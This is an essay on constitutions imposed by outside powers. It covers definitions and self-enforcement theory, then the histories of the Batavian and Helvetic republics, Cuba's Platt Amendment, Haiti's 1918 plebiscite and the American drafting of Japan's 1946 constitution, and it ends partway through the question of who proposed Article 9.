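# Imposed constitutions from postwar Japan and Germany to Iraq

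## What makes a constitution imposed, and are there degrees of it?

A constitution is imposed when its decisive terms come from someone whom the people it governs did not authorise and could not refuse without unacceptable consequences. Usually this is a foreign power that has just won a war. Departing colonial governments, peace mediators, United Nations administrators and a country's own generals have also written constitutions, or tightly limited their contents, without the authorisation of the people governed by them. The standard examples are Japan and West Germany after the Second World War. Much of the scholarly debate about the idea dates from the American occupation of Iraq, which began in 2003.

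In January 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Allied occupation of Japan, predicted that a constitution forced on the Japanese by bayonet would last only as long as the bayonets stayed. Andrew Arato's essay on Iraq, *Interim Imposition* (2004), opens with an official's record of the remark. Within weeks of MacArthur's prediction, American officers wrote most of a Japanese constitution in little more than a week, yet it is still in force and has never been amended. *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, identifies forty-two occupation constitutions since 1816, meaning those adopted during or shortly after a foreign occupation, and only a few of them led to a stable democracy.

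### What a constitution does, and who may make one

A constitution sets up a system of government, gives institutions their powers, limits those powers and regulates relations between the institutions and the people. Galligan and Versteeg (2013), in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, point out that it both restrains rulers and enables them to rule. Conventions and habits grow up around the text and can stretch a clause or leave it without effect. Law (2013), in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, calls the document the "large-C" constitution and the working rules the "small-c" constitution. An occupier can dictate a document in a week but has much less control over the habits that form around it.

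Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution, as distinct from the powers that a constitution gives to parliaments, courts and presidents. The Abbé Sieyès, a French revolutionary pamphleteer, gave the classic statement of the idea in 1789, when he assigned this authority to the nation. Dann and Al-Ali (2006), in *The Internationalized Pouvoir Constituant*, set out what follows from it. The nation breaks with the old order and creates a single supreme text, unbound by any earlier law. It may act through a convention whose draft the voters then approve, through an assembly that both writes and adopts the text, or through a referendum on a draft of any origin. Politicians do most of the work, but only as agents of the whole people. Foreigners have no role in this account, and on a strict view any outside influence makes the act less democratic.

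A well-known gap in this picture is that somebody has to settle who belongs to "the people" before the people can act. Stratilatis (2018), in *Avoidance of Constitutional Imposition and Democratic Constituent Power in Divided, Conflict-Ridden Societies*, examines this problem in places such as Bosnia, where outside powers helped decide the territory, and therefore the membership, of the people who were supposedly giving themselves a constitution. He quotes the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who holds that someone who speaks for a "we" exercises constituent power only if the people addressed later act as that "we".

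Hans Agné, another theorist whom Stratilatis discusses, rejects a purely internal founding even as an ideal. In his view, a people is democratically legitimate only if those who will not be its citizens can also recognise it as a people. He would allow foreign states to intervene in a founding where a state constrains the autonomy of people inside or outside its borders, provided that they act to increase autonomy for as many people as possible. An occupier that writes the rules mainly to secure an ally or a military base does not meet that condition.

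Legitimacy is separate from authorship. Fallon (2005), in *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, distinguishes three kinds. A constitution has legal legitimacy if its makers followed valid legal steps, sociological legitimacy if the people it governs accept it, and moral legitimacy if it deserves their acceptance. Harel and Shinar (2022), in *Two concepts of constitutional legitimacy*, treat sociological legitimacy as a factual question about why people are willing to be bound, and moral legitimacy as a question of whether people have a reason to obey. They think a constitution with a weak claim to represent its people may still be morally legitimate if its content is just.

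An occupier's text can pass through every required legal procedure and still have little public support, and a text with doubtful legal origins can win real loyalty. Many disputes about imposed constitutions are never resolved because one side is arguing about how the text was made and the other about whether the population accepts it.

### Rival definitions

Noah Feldman, an American law professor who advised on Iraq's interim constitution, distinguished an older kind of imposition from a newer one in a 2005 article, which Tecimer summarises in *Scholarship in “Plain English”*. In the older kind, the victor writes the text. Feldman's examples are Germany and Japan, and he thinks this no longer happens. In the newer kind, local drafters write the text, sometimes under occupation, while outsiders press them to include liberal guarantees and everyone professes a belief in democratic self-determination.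 Feldman names three American groups that applied such pressure in Iraq: human-rights advocates, neoconservatives who hoped for a secular state on the Turkish model, and evangelicals who opposed any official role for Islam.

The newer kind creates its own conflict when a majority wants a constitution that gives women or a religious minority lower status, because outsiders cannot fully respect the majority's choice and also insist on equality. Feldman (2006), in *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion*, warns that equality adopted on foreign insistence may become a formality, because outside pressure is by definition temporary.

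Frederick Schauer, also writing in 2005, started from the movement of constitutional ideas and distinguished four kinds of constitution. Roughly, an indigenous constitution grows from a country's own ideas, a transplanted one borrows from abroad, an imposed one is adopted under force, and a transnational one draws on norms shared internationally. These distinctions help readers avoid the common mistake of treating foreign content as proof that a constitution was imposed.

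Galligan and Versteeg list four ways foreign provisions enter a constitution: coercion, competition for investment, learning from other countries, and the wish for international acceptance. Nigeria's came by coercion, as Britain's Colonial Office insisted on a standard bill of rights for Nigeria and other colonies as they approached independence. Romania's drafters imitated the Belgian constitution in 1866 without being coerced, because Belgium had thrived among larger powers. *Constitutional drafting and external influence* (Al-Ali 2010) separates the active intervention of foreign states, international bodies, foundations and individual advisers from the passive effect of norms and rules that drafters have to take into account.

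Albert (2017), in *Constitutions Imposed with Consent?*, defines the term most broadly. He counts a constitution as imposed if an external actor creates, governs or adapts it, directly or indirectly, and calls such constitutions heteronomous, meaning subject to another's rule. His definition includes constitutions imposed with consent, which outsiders amend, adjudicate or interpret with local actors' permission. In Canada, for example, the British Parliament kept the power to amend the constitution from the early 1930s until 1982 because Canadian politicians had asked it to.

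The example is a good one, but the label fits poorly. "Delegation" seems the better word, since Canadians had requested the arrangement, faced no penalty for refusing it, and eventually brought the power to Canada. Albert himself accepts that such cases are closer to self-determined choice than those that follow a conquest.

A constitution can also be imposed from inside a country. Yaniv Roznai, a constitutional scholar, treats "internally imposed constitutions" as a separate category. Stratilatis cites Turkey's 1982 constitution and the one General Pinochet introduced in Chile in 1980 as examples, and observes that such texts leave the people little or no room to reject them. If domestic dictators can impose constitutions, the common element is that the governed had no real power to refuse, and foreign involvement cannot be the defining feature.

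### Is every founding an imposition?

Law would rather drop the category of imposed constitutions. He begins with Japan, where he reads opinion data from the time as evidence that the public wanted more change than its discredited leaders did. He concludes that constitution-making always involves several authors and audiences, and always combines negotiation with coercion, so that some people win and others are marginalized. If every founding involves some imposition, he argues, the contrast between imposed and unimposed constitutions is a false dichotomy and the concept explains nothing.

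His premise is sound. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020) describes even the American founding as "a fiction struggling to become fact". The people in whose name the framers wrote had quarrelled bitterly over the text, and the Constitution gained its authority because both winners and losers then supported the new republic and saw themselves as its authors.

The conclusion does not follow, though, because something can be present everywhere in very different amounts. Dann and Al-Ali sort outside influence into total, partial and marginal degrees. Bosnia is their case of total influence, because the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia negotiated abroad and the constitution took effect as an annex to their peace agreement, without a referendum. In South Africa in the 1990s the influence was marginal, since domestic negotiators asked foreign experts for advice but kept control of procedure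 and content. Most recent cases, including East Timor, Iraq and Sudan, fall in between. Outsiders steer the process to some extent, but domestic bodies keep the final power to draft and adopt the constitution. The boundaries are open to dispute. Stratilatis cites an account in which the legislatures of Bosnia's two constituent entities did approve the text, which would make Bosnia a slightly less extreme case.

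A party that loses a vote in an elected assembly still took part in the decision, and it can campaign for an amendment and perhaps win, but people under occupation may have had no say in whether they would get a new constitution at all.

Law's account of Japan depends on this kind of distinction. He describes MacArthur's manoeuvre as agenda control, a way to bypass a resistant elite and put a popular document before the country. On this account, the constitution was imposed on the cabinet much more than on the voters. Imposition is therefore a relation in which somebody forces particular terms on a particular group, and the same constitution can be imposed on some of the people it governs and welcome to others. The term is still usable, but it calls for narrower questions about who forced which terms on whom.

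### Five questions for comparing cases

The disputes above depend on facts that a historian can usually check. The five questions below combine elements of the rival definitions, though none of the scholars discussed here uses exactly this set.

1. Who drafted the text?
2. What could nobody on the receiving side negotiate?
3. Who could refuse, and at what cost?
4. Who ratified it?
5. How easily could the people change it later?

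Authorship is the most discussed criterion for imposition but probably the least decisive. American officials typed up the draft of Iraq's 2005 constitution and translated changes to it for Iraqi lawmakers, yet the result departs from basic American beliefs, notably in making Islam a constraint on legislation. The Americans who drafted Japan's constitution also departed from their own model by keeping an emperor and a parliamentary system. Elkins and colleagues take this as a sign that the drafters cared more about workable institutions than about exporting their own.

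A short list of fixed terms can matter more than a long foreign draft, and it also matters who fixed the terms. In South Africa, 34 principles bound the elected assembly that wrote the final constitution, but rival South African parties had negotiated those principles among themselves. Iraq's interim constitution of 2004 put similar limits on a future assembly. *Interim Imposition* treats the similarity as a paradox, because the Iraqi document resembled a negotiated settlement but was imposed.

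The main test of whether a constitution is imposed is what a government risks by refusing it. A defeated government that rejects the victor's draft may prolong the occupation or bring on harsher terms, while a government that ignores a hired expert loses only the advice.

Ratification is the formal approval of a constitution by popular vote or by an assembly. A large yes vote is weak evidence of consent if a no vote would have left the same army in charge. Arato applies three tests to interim constitutions that also help interpret such votes. He asks whether all the significant political groups took part (plurality), whether the public could follow the negotiations and had time to absorb them (publicity), and whether the constitution's makers followed legal rules (legality).

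Entrenchment rules, which make all or part of a constitution harder to change than ordinary law, can keep the imposer's terms in place long after the imposer has gone. If people leave a constitution unamended when they are free to change it, that is some evidence that they accept it, but it is very little evidence if the rules forbid amendment or a foreign official can block it.

The degree of imposition can't be reduced to a single score, because foreigners may write a constitution but leave it open to amendment, or local authors may write one while foreign troops are stationed nearby.

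### Why a constitution lasts without an enforcer

Degrees of imposition describe how a constitution began. To explain why some constitutions last, Elkins and colleagues use game theory, particularly the work of the political scientist Barry Weingast. Firms can go to court to enforce a contract, but the parties to a constitution have nobody above them to enforce its terms. It therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, which means that every powerful group does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Some groups will still get a worse deal than others, but they keep to it as long as they expect a fight or a new negotiation to leave them worse off.

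Rulers have reasons to break a constitution, and citizens find it hard to stop them. Suppose a country has two groups of citizens and a ruler who can survive the anger of one group but not of both. If the ruler breaks the constitution, each group loses 3 unless both resist. If both resist, they stop the breach and each loses only 1, from the effort of resisting. A group that resists alone loses 4, because it suffers both losses. Each group should therefore resist only if it expects the other to. Both groups resisting and neither resisting are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the groups expect of each other.

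A written constitution can shift those expectations. If everyone knows the rule and regards it as binding, a breach becomes a public signal that lets people act together. Game theorists call this a focal point. A ruler who expects joint resistance has little reason to break the rule, so it may hold for years without anyone having to defend it.

Elkins and colleagues think that occupation constitutions make poor focal points. Citizens are less likely to know the text, since the occupiers and a few local politicians usually write it behind closed doors. They are also less likely to respect it, since foreign rules may not match their own ideas about the limits of government, and nationalism is often strong after a war.

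A foreign enforcer makes the problem worse. In the example, suppose each group believes that the occupier will probably undo the breach anyway. Once a group puts the chance above two in three, its expected loss from staying at home falls below 1, the loss from protesting, so it will stay at home even if it is sure that the other group will resist. People who leave enforcement to a garrison also lose the habit of watching their rulers, which they need once the garrison leaves. Bargains among a few leaders are no safer then, because they too depended on the occupier.

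Elkins and colleagues borrow the example of Cuba from the legal scholar Paul Carrington. The United States occupied the island after the Spanish-American War, and the Platt Amendment, an American law whose terms went into Cuba's 1902 constitution, provided for American intervention if democratic institutions failed. This gave Cuban factions a reason not to compromise, since each could hope to bring the Americans in on its side. The clause therefore helped produce the disorder it was meant to prevent.

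It is less clear whose support a constitution most needs. Feldman thinks it is the local elite's, because constitutional practices become custom when powerful people find that the practices serve their interests. Law thinks it is the people's, and points out that Japan's governing party has long wanted to dilute the constitution's pacifist provisions but voters and opposition parties have prevented it. Both views can fit the theory of self-enforcement, under which a constitution needs the support of whoever could overturn it. Those people are different in a country with competitive elections than in one where four militia leaders control the capital.

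Foreign origin may be less of a handicap than the theory implies. *Lessons from Constitutional Culture and the History of Constitutional Transfer* argues that a constitution has the best chance when its ideas are indigenous, and that the source of its adoption is secondary. Galligan and Versteeg doubt that even the source of the ideas matters much. They compare Nigeria's independence constitution, which ended in civil war, with Japan's, which the Japanese reinterpreted until it fitted them, and conclude that origin is at most marginally related to success.

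Miller (2025) argues that rules about political power, which most scholars assume are especially hard to transplant, can sometimes spread quickly as an ideology, by which he means the use of ideas for social domination. A borrowed constitution might take root this way because an ambitious local politician may become known as its leading advocate, or build a movement around it, and could then lose their career if it fails.

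## How did foreign powers dictate constitutions before 1945?

A conqueror who wanted control of a country traditionally annexed or colonized it. Elkins and colleagues regard leaving the state standing and rebuilding its political system as a fairly new strategy. Their count starts in 1816, so it leaves out the "sister republics" of the 1790s, when revolutionary France turned several neighbours, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, into allied states with constitutions on the French pattern. The law that now limits what an occupier may change did not yet exist. A century later the United States used comparable methods in Cuba and Haiti.

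### The Netherlands

In 1795 Dutch revolutionaries, with the help of a French army, overthrew the stadtholder, the hereditary leader from the House of Orange. They founded the Batavian Republic and elected a National Assembly to write a constitution. Its members disagreed about whether the country should remain a federation of provinces or become a centralised state, and on 8 August 1797 voters rejected their compromise by about four to one.

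*Democratie in kinderschoenen* (De Jong, 2018), a study of the first two Dutch constitutional referendums, describes how supporters of a centralised state expelled their leading opponents from the assembly on 22 January 1798, with the backing of the French ambassador, Charles Delacroix, and French generals. They needed to avoid a second referendum defeat. When the drafting committee presented a new constitution in March, the committee's chairman asked for measures to secure the people's "free verdict" in favour of adopting it.

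The assembly obliged by ordering commissioners to purge the local meetings in which citizens voted. Every voter had to sign a declaration of unalterable aversion to the stadtholder's government, federalism, aristocracy and anarchy. Before they could sign, the commissioners were to turn away men who had never used their vote before the coup, known supporters of the stadtholder or of a federal system, and anyone known to dislike the new order. Professional soldiers and sailors, almost none of whom had been eligible before, received the vote for this one occasion, although many were foreigners who served for pay. Citizens had two weeks to obtain and read the draft.

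Delacroix had argued for the purge. He also objected to a plan to count the result by meeting instead of by individual vote, because he saw a constitution as a social contract that only individual citizens could make.

On 23 April 1798 the constitution passed easily. Leaving out the soldiers, de Jong calculates 34 yes votes and 3 no votes for every 500 inhabitants, against 7 and 29 the year before. The purge cannot fully explain the change. If it had only removed opponents, turnout would have dropped, but civilian turnout hardly moved, from 136,716 votes to 137,357. Soldiers' votes brought the 1798 total to 165,510. Since the rules admitted only men who had taken part before the coup, many of the same people probably voted no in 1797 and yes in 1798. Some of them had good reason to, because supporters of a centralised state had disliked the compromise of 1797 and the new text gave them what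 they wanted. In Brabant, in the south, the count per 500 inhabitants went from 1 yes and 65 no to 73 yes and 12 no. Genuine changes of mind, exclusion and fear all contributed to the result, but nobody can now say how much each contributed.

A second coup removed the radicals in June 1798, but the new government kept their constitution. The central executive soon could not keep up with local business, local officials obstructed it, and the constitution barred any amendment before the end of 1803. Napoleon, who by then ruled France, wanted a more effective ally and a better source of revenue.

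Van Diepen (2017), in *Grondslag van de Bataafse referenda*, describes how the Dutch executive forced through a new constitution in 1801. When the legislature rejected the draft, French soldiers helped the executive close the chamber, and members had to consent. From 1 to 6 October, citizens could sign "yes" or "no" in public registers, and the groups purged in 1798 could take part again. Only about one eligible voter in six signed, with 16,771 in favour and 52,219 against. The executive counted everyone who had not signed as a supporter, which produced 364,200 yes votes, or 87 per cent, and declared the constitution adopted. Van Swinden, a member of the executive, protested against the method, but his colleagues overruled him.

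They used it again in 1805, when Napoleon wanted a single head of government in the Netherlands. This time 14,093 citizens voted yes and 136 voted no, on a turnout of under four per cent, but the government announced 353,000 votes in favour. In 1806 Napoleon made his brother Louis king without asking the voters.

After the French left in 1813, the stadtholder's son returned as sovereign prince, and his committee took over large parts of Louis's constitution. Van Diepen calls the new constitution's arrangement of royal power largely a copy of its French predecessor. The States General, which had represented the provinces in the Dutch Republic, came back as a body representing the whole nation. The House of Orange had an interest in keeping the changes, since a king over a unified country had far more power than a stadtholder among seven provinces. The process of adopting the constitution was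 no more democratic than before. The government picked 600 notables to approve the constitution of 1814, of whom 474 turned up and 26 voted against.

### Switzerland

The old Swiss Confederation was a military alliance of self-governing cantons with almost no central government. Some cantons ruled other districts as subjects, as Bern ruled Vaud. French troops invaded early in 1798, and the Confederation collapsed in March. Peter Ochs, a politician from Basel who wanted a Swiss revolution, drafted a constitution on the French model, and the French government had it revised in Paris. On 12 April deputies meeting at Aarau proclaimed the Helvetic Republic. Its constitution created a two-chamber legislature and a small executive board like the French Directory, and it reduced the cantons to administrative districts.

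The Helvetic Republic remained unstable as centralists and federalists fought over the form of the state, and one proposed constitution followed another in 1801 and 1802. The last of these went to a vote in which abstentions counted as approval, and it passed although more citizens voted against it than for it.

The French withdrew their troops in July 1802. In August a revolt began, mostly among country people. Some had only wooden clubs for weapons, which gave the revolt its name, the Stecklikrieg ("war of sticks"). The Helvetic government lost Bern in September and the republic fell apart. French troops then returned, and Napoleon called Swiss representatives to Paris. On 19 February 1803 he issued the Act of Mediation, which abolished the Helvetic Republic and restored the cantons' self-government.

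The Act was as much an imposition as Ochs's constitution, but it met far less resistance. This fits Elkins and colleagues' view that foreign rules win little respect when they clash with local ideas of government. The Helvetic constitution tried to replace centuries of cantonal autonomy all at once, and the Act restored most of that autonomy. But Napoleon's army backed the Act for as long as it lasted, which may also explain the weaker resistance.

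The Act did not restore the old ranking of territories. Vaud and other former subject districts became cantons equal to Bern, and they kept that standing under the Federal Treaty that the cantons concluded in 1815, after Napoleon's fall. As in the Netherlands, the imposed change that survived was one that a powerful local group had reason to defend. The centralised state had few such defenders, and the Swiss did not create a strong national government until 1848, after a short civil war.

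### Cuba

In 1900, two years after the United States took Cuba from Spain, the military governor, General Leonard Wood, called a constitutional convention. Its thirty-one delegates met in Havana that November and by February 1901 had adopted a constitution that was mostly their own work.

In March, however, the United States Congress attached the Platt Amendment to an army spending bill. Its seven provisions limited Cuba's power to make treaties and take on debt, required it to provide land for American naval stations, and gave the United States a right to intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government able to protect life, property and liberty. Under the law, the president could hand over the island only when Cuba had accepted all seven. The delegates had to choose between limited independence and continued military government. They tried to accept the terms with their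 own interpretation attached, but Washington refused. On 12 June 1901 a majority voted to add the provisions to the constitution as they stood. The occupation ended on 20 May 1902, and a 1903 treaty repeated the terms.

The American right to intervene could strongly discourage Cuban factions from compromising, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that winning office is worth 10 to an opposition party, that the government offers it a compromise worth 3, and that a revolt would bring it losses of 1. If the rebels have one chance in ten of defeating the army, the revolt is worth nothing on average (a tenth of 10, minus the losses of 1), and the party should take the compromise. Now suppose that the Americans will land, stop the fighting and hold a new election that the party has an even chance of winning. The rebels then only have to cause enough disorder to bring the Americans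 in, and the revolt is worth 4 (half of 10, minus 1), which is more than the compromise.

The government has no reason to offer even the compromise worth 3 if it expects American troops to protect it as the lawful authority.

In 1906 Cuba's Liberals, who claimed that the government had stolen the previous election, revolted in the hope that American pressure would bring a new vote. President Tomás Estrada Palma asked Washington for troops. When an American mission proposed a settlement that kept him in office but required new elections for Congress, he resigned, and his supporters left Cuba without a government so that the Americans would have to form one. The Americans governed from September 1906 to February 1909, and the Liberals won the elections held before they left.

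Cuba and the United States cancelled the 1903 treaty in 1934, ending the US right to intervene in Cuba, although the United States kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Cubans replaced the rest of the 1901 constitution in 1940.

### Haiti

American marines occupied Haiti in 1915. The American government wanted a new constitution that would, among other things, let foreigners own land. The demand was sensitive because Haiti was founded by a slave revolt, and its earlier constitutions had barred foreign landowners to guard against the planters' return. The Haitian legislature refused the American draft and began to write its own. In 1917 President Philippe Sudré Dartiguenave, who owed his position to the Americans, dissolved the legislature, and the American officer in command of the Haitian gendarmerie enforced the order.

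With the legislature dissolved, the occupation put its constitution to a plebiscite on 12 June 1918. The official count was 98,294 in favour (99.2 per cent) and 769 against. Fewer than one Haitian in twenty voted. Even the purged Dutch vote of 1798 had drawn more than seven per cent of the inhabitants, not counting soldiers.

The constitution had liberal provisions for direct election of the Senate, trial by jury, and freedom of assembly and of the press. It also allowed foreigners to own land and legalized everything the American occupation had done. But because it let the president choose the date of the next legislative elections, Haiti had no elected legislature for most of the occupation.

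Franklin Roosevelt, who had been Assistant Secretary of the Navy, boasted while running for vice president in 1920 that he had written Haiti's constitution himself. Historians doubt this and credit most of the drafting to other American officials. The boast hurt him politically because Republicans used it as evidence of how the administration treated small neighbouring countries.

### What a vote under guard can show

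Later Haitian votes make the 1918 figure hard to take seriously. In 1928, with Haiti still under occupation, voters approved thirteen amendments by at least 97 per cent each. One replaced a ban on prior censorship with a promise of press freedom "under the conditions determined by law". In 1935, after the marines had gone, the official count for extending President Sténio Vincent's term was 614,217 to 297. The results were much the same whether a foreign army or a Haitian president controlled the polls, and they probably would have been whatever the voters thought.

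Votes against these constitutions are better evidence of opinion than votes for them, because all the pressure was to vote yes. In 1801 more than 52,000 Dutch citizens publicly signed against the constitution while French troops were in the country, outnumbering supporters by three to one. This is good evidence of opposition among people who cared enough to sign, but it shows little about the five in six who did not. Van Diepen attributes the low turnout mainly to exhaustion after years of upheaval, but some people may have been afraid to sign, and others may have seen no point in a vote whose result the government had already arranged. Abstention under these conditions can't be treated as consent or as proof of resistance.

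The rules of a vote also show what its organisers expected. The Dutch radicals purged the electorate after it rejected a draft. In 1805 the government wrote to the legislature that referendum results often failed to match theoretical assumptions. It proposed to count the vote as it had in 1801, which suggests that it doubted it would win otherwise.

The Swiss began to dismantle the Helvetic Republic within weeks of the French withdrawal. The Dutch could have returned to their old federation after 1813 but kept a unified state.

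### The five questions

In each of the four countries, someone refused the terms or could have. The consequences for them differed, as did the chance to change the terms later.

| | Netherlands (1798, 1801) | Switzerland (1798, 1803) | Cuba (1901) | Haiti (1918) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the text? | Dutch politicians, with French backing | Ochs, with changes made in Paris; then Napoleon | Cuban delegates, except for the Platt terms, which came from the US Congress | American officials |
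| What could nobody negotiate? | A centralised state in 1798; a government that suited Napoleon in 1801 | A republic on the French model; then Napoleon's settlement | The seven Platt provisions | Foreign ownership of land; the validity of the occupation's acts |
| Who could refuse, and at what cost? | The voters did in 1797, and a coup followed | Rebels did in 1802, and French troops returned | The convention, at the price of continued military rule | The legislature did, and lost its existence |
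| Who ratified it? | A purged electorate in 1798; a minority of voters plus the abstainers in 1801 | Deputies at Aarau in 1798; no popular vote in 1803 | The convention | A plebiscite in which few took part |
| How easily could the people change it later? | No amendment allowed before 1804, though the government broke the rule in 1801 | Only as France permitted, until Napoleon's fall | The Platt terms only with American agreement, which came in 1934 | Only with American approval, until the marines left |

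## Who wrote Japan's constitution, and why has it never been amended?

When the occupation began in 1945, Japan already had a constitution, the Meiji Constitution of 1889. It made the emperor sovereign, and ministers answered to him rather than to the Diet, the national parliament. The men around the emperor held the real power, and by the 1930s the armed forces held much of it. The American officers who ran the occupation thought this system had encouraged Japan's militarism. Japan's ministers mostly thought militarists had abused a sound constitution, and wanted to change it as little as possible.

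### From Potsdam to a leaked draft

The Allies set their terms for Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945. Japan's government had to remove the obstacles to democracy and establish freedom of speech, religion and thought. Allied troops would leave once it had done so and Japan had a peaceful government that reflected the "freely expressed will of the Japanese people". The terms did not mention a new constitution, and for the first few months the Americans left any revision of the existing one to the Japanese.

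In October 1945 MacArthur told the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, to undertake a full reform. The cabinet set up a committee under Joji Matsumoto, a professor of commercial law with close ties to the big industrial conglomerates, which worked in secret through the winter. In Washington, *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946), a paper by the State-War-Navy Coordinating Subcommittee for the Far East, listed the changes that the occupation should insist on. It advised MacArthur to order them only as a last resort, because the Japanese would be less likely to support reforms they knew the Allies had imposed.

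On 1 February 1946 the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun printed one of the Matsumoto committee's drafts. The National Diet Library's *Article from the Mainichi Shimbun* (2003) reports that committee members considered this version comparatively liberal, but that the Mainichi criticised it as too conservative and other newspapers were just as critical. The next day General Courtney Whitney, who headed the occupation's Government Section, told MacArthur that the public did not support the draft. He suggested that the Americans write one themselves, and MacArthur agreed.

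MacArthur also had reason to hurry. The Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied governments, was due to start work in Washington at the end of February, and its members believed they had authority over constitutional reform in Japan. Some of the Allies wanted to try Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal. MacArthur feared serious violence if they removed him, so he wanted to settle the emperor's future before the commission could.

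### Six days in February

On 3 February MacArthur gave Whitney a short list of what he called "musts", reproduced in the National Diet Library's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander*. The emperor would remain at the head of the state but use his powers only as the constitution and the will of the people allowed. Japan would renounce war, "even for preserving its own security", and would never have an army, navy or air force. MacArthur also wanted to abolish the privileges of the nobility and model the budget on the British system. Colonel Charles Kades, who led the drafting, later said he doubted anyone on his team knew what the British system was.

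According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Six Days to Reinvent Japan*, Whitney assembled about twenty-five Americans on 4 February, swore them to secrecy and gave them six days to draft the constitution. The group included five lawyers, a doctor, a novelist and a former congressman, but no constitutional scholars. Kades admitted that his knowledge of Japan was "zero". Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Japan, drove around Tokyo's libraries in a jeep to borrow foreign constitutions, taking only a few from each to avoid making the librarians suspicious.

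The Americans also had translations of drafts that Japanese parties and private groups had published. Elkins and colleagues note that a draft by a civilian Constitution Study Group had impressed several key members of the American staff. Some Japanese ideas therefore reached the text through people the cabinet had not consulted.

Sirota wrote the articles on women's rights. She had little to copy from the Japanese drafts, and the United States Constitution has no equal-rights clause. Kades kept her general guarantees of equality but cut her specific ones, such as public assistance for expectant mothers and free school supplies, because he thought they belonged in ordinary law. Sirota argued that officials would evade general guarantees, and she cried when she lost the argument.

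When MacArthur received the draft on 10 February, he ordered the removal of a clause that would have barred any future amendment limiting or cancelling the freedoms it guaranteed. The clause had already caused a dispute among the drafters, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003). Without it, the Japanese could legally change any part of the constitution later.

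Matsumoto knew nothing of this work. On 8 February he submitted an outline of his own revision, which changed the Meiji text's description of the emperor from "sacred and inviolable" to "supreme and inviolable".

### The meeting of 13 February

Whitney and three of his officers went to the residence of the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, who was waiting with Matsumoto and notes on Matsumoto's draft. Whitney rejected that draft, handed over the American one in English and went out to the garden while the Japanese read it. When they apologised for keeping him waiting, he said the Americans had been enjoying "your atomic sunshine", and an American bomber then flew over the house and rattled the windows.

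Whitney told the Japanese ministers that MacArthur was ready to put the draft directly to the Japanese people if the cabinet refused it. *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* reports that he also warned it would be difficult to ensure the emperor's fate if Japan did not accept. In the milder American record, Whitney said that MacArthur was protecting Hirohito from the other Allies but was not all-powerful, and that the new constitution would make the emperor's position almost unassailable. Matsumoto took this as a threat. The ministers had to weigh the same risk whether Whitney meant to threaten them or to describe the danger fairly.

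The cabinet hesitated for nine days. Jiro Shirasu, an aide to Yoshida, wrote to Whitney that the two sides wanted to reach the same place, but that the Americans were going by air and the Japanese by jeep over bumpy roads. Matsumoto sent another defence of his own draft. Whitney did not change his position, and on 22 February the cabinet in effect accepted. Ministers did not receive the full text until the 25th.

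### What the Japanese changed

Matsumoto then translated the American draft into Japanese and used the translation to alter it. According to Elkins and colleagues, he left out the preamble and the Diet's power to pass the law governing the imperial household, and he tried to remove a sentence that described human rights as the fruit of the "age-old struggle of man to be free". The Americans noticed, and in an all-night session on 4 and 5 March the two sides went through the text line by line and restored most of the American draft. One lasting change was in the rights chapter, which refers to *kokumin*, Japanese nationals, where the American draft had covered everyone in the country.

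The cabinet won two major changes by arguing openly. The Americans dropped a clause that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land, which the ministers regarded as communism. The Americans had also planned a single-chamber parliament, but accepted a second chamber as long as voters elected it. Both changes brought the text closer to the United States Constitution, which protects private property and establishes a two-chamber Congress.

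On 6 March the government published an outline of the constitution as its own work. Few people believed this, and one Japanese journalist said the text "smelled of butter", meaning it was obviously American. But both sides needed the pretence, because MacArthur wanted to present the other Allies with a Japanese decision that was out of his hands, and the ministers did not want to look like messengers for a foreign army.

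A version in everyday Japanese followed in April. The Meiji Constitution was in archaic language that most people found hard to read. Elkins and colleagues think the new version's plain wording later helped citizens recognise breaches, which they must be able to do for a constitution to be self-enforcing.

In the same month, voters elected a new House of Representatives, and women voted for the first time. The occupation had barred many prewar politicians from running. American officials described the election as a kind of referendum on the constitution, but few candidates discussed it. The new members debated the text vigorously through the summer and made some minor changes, while the responsible minister, Tokujiro Kanamori, kept up the pretense that the government had written it.

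A Diet committee under Hitoshi Ashida added a phrase to Article 9, so that Japan would not maintain armed forces "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph", which renounces war as a means of settling international disputes. The phrase later became important because it made it possible to argue that forces for self-defence were allowed. The Far Eastern Commission saw the loophole and insisted on another clause requiring all ministers to be civilians.

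On 7 October the House of Representatives approved the final text by 342 votes to 5, according to Nuremberg Media's *Japans House of Representatives Adopts Post War Constitution* (2021). The emperor promulgated it on 3 November 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947.

Legally, the new constitution was an amendment to the Meiji constitution. The emperor proposed it, his Privy Council examined it, and two-thirds of both houses approved it, including the unelected House of Peers. This preserved legal continuity but raised the question of how an emperor who held sovereignty could use his amending power to give it to the people. The constitutional scholar Toshiyoshi Miyazawa, who had written the draft leaked in the Mainichi, gave a well-known answer. He argued that sovereignty had already passed to the people in August 1945, when Japan accepted the Potsdam terms, and that the 1946 procedure only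 put this legal revolution in the form of an amendment.

### Who proposed Article 9?

MacArthur's note of 3 February contains the ban on war and armed forces, but historians disagree about where he got the idea. MacArthur wrote in his memoirs that Shidehara had proposed the ban to him a few days earlier, and Shidehara also claimed the idea as his own.

Both parties rarely agree on such a point, but MacArthur and Shidehara each had a reason to tell the story. When MacArthur first told it publicly, in 1951, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and it suited him to credit a Japanese politician with a clause that now stood in the way. Shidehara could make the clause easier for the Japanese to accept by calling it his.

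The conduct of Shidehara's government also counts against the story. Matsumoto's submission of 8 February came with a separate paper on the army and navy provisions. According to the National Diet Library's *Matsumoto Draft Submitted to GHQ*, he prepared it because he expected the Americans to be inflexible about the military. This suggests that if Shidehara had just offered to give up armed forces altogether, he had not told Matsumoto, the minister in charge of the constitution.

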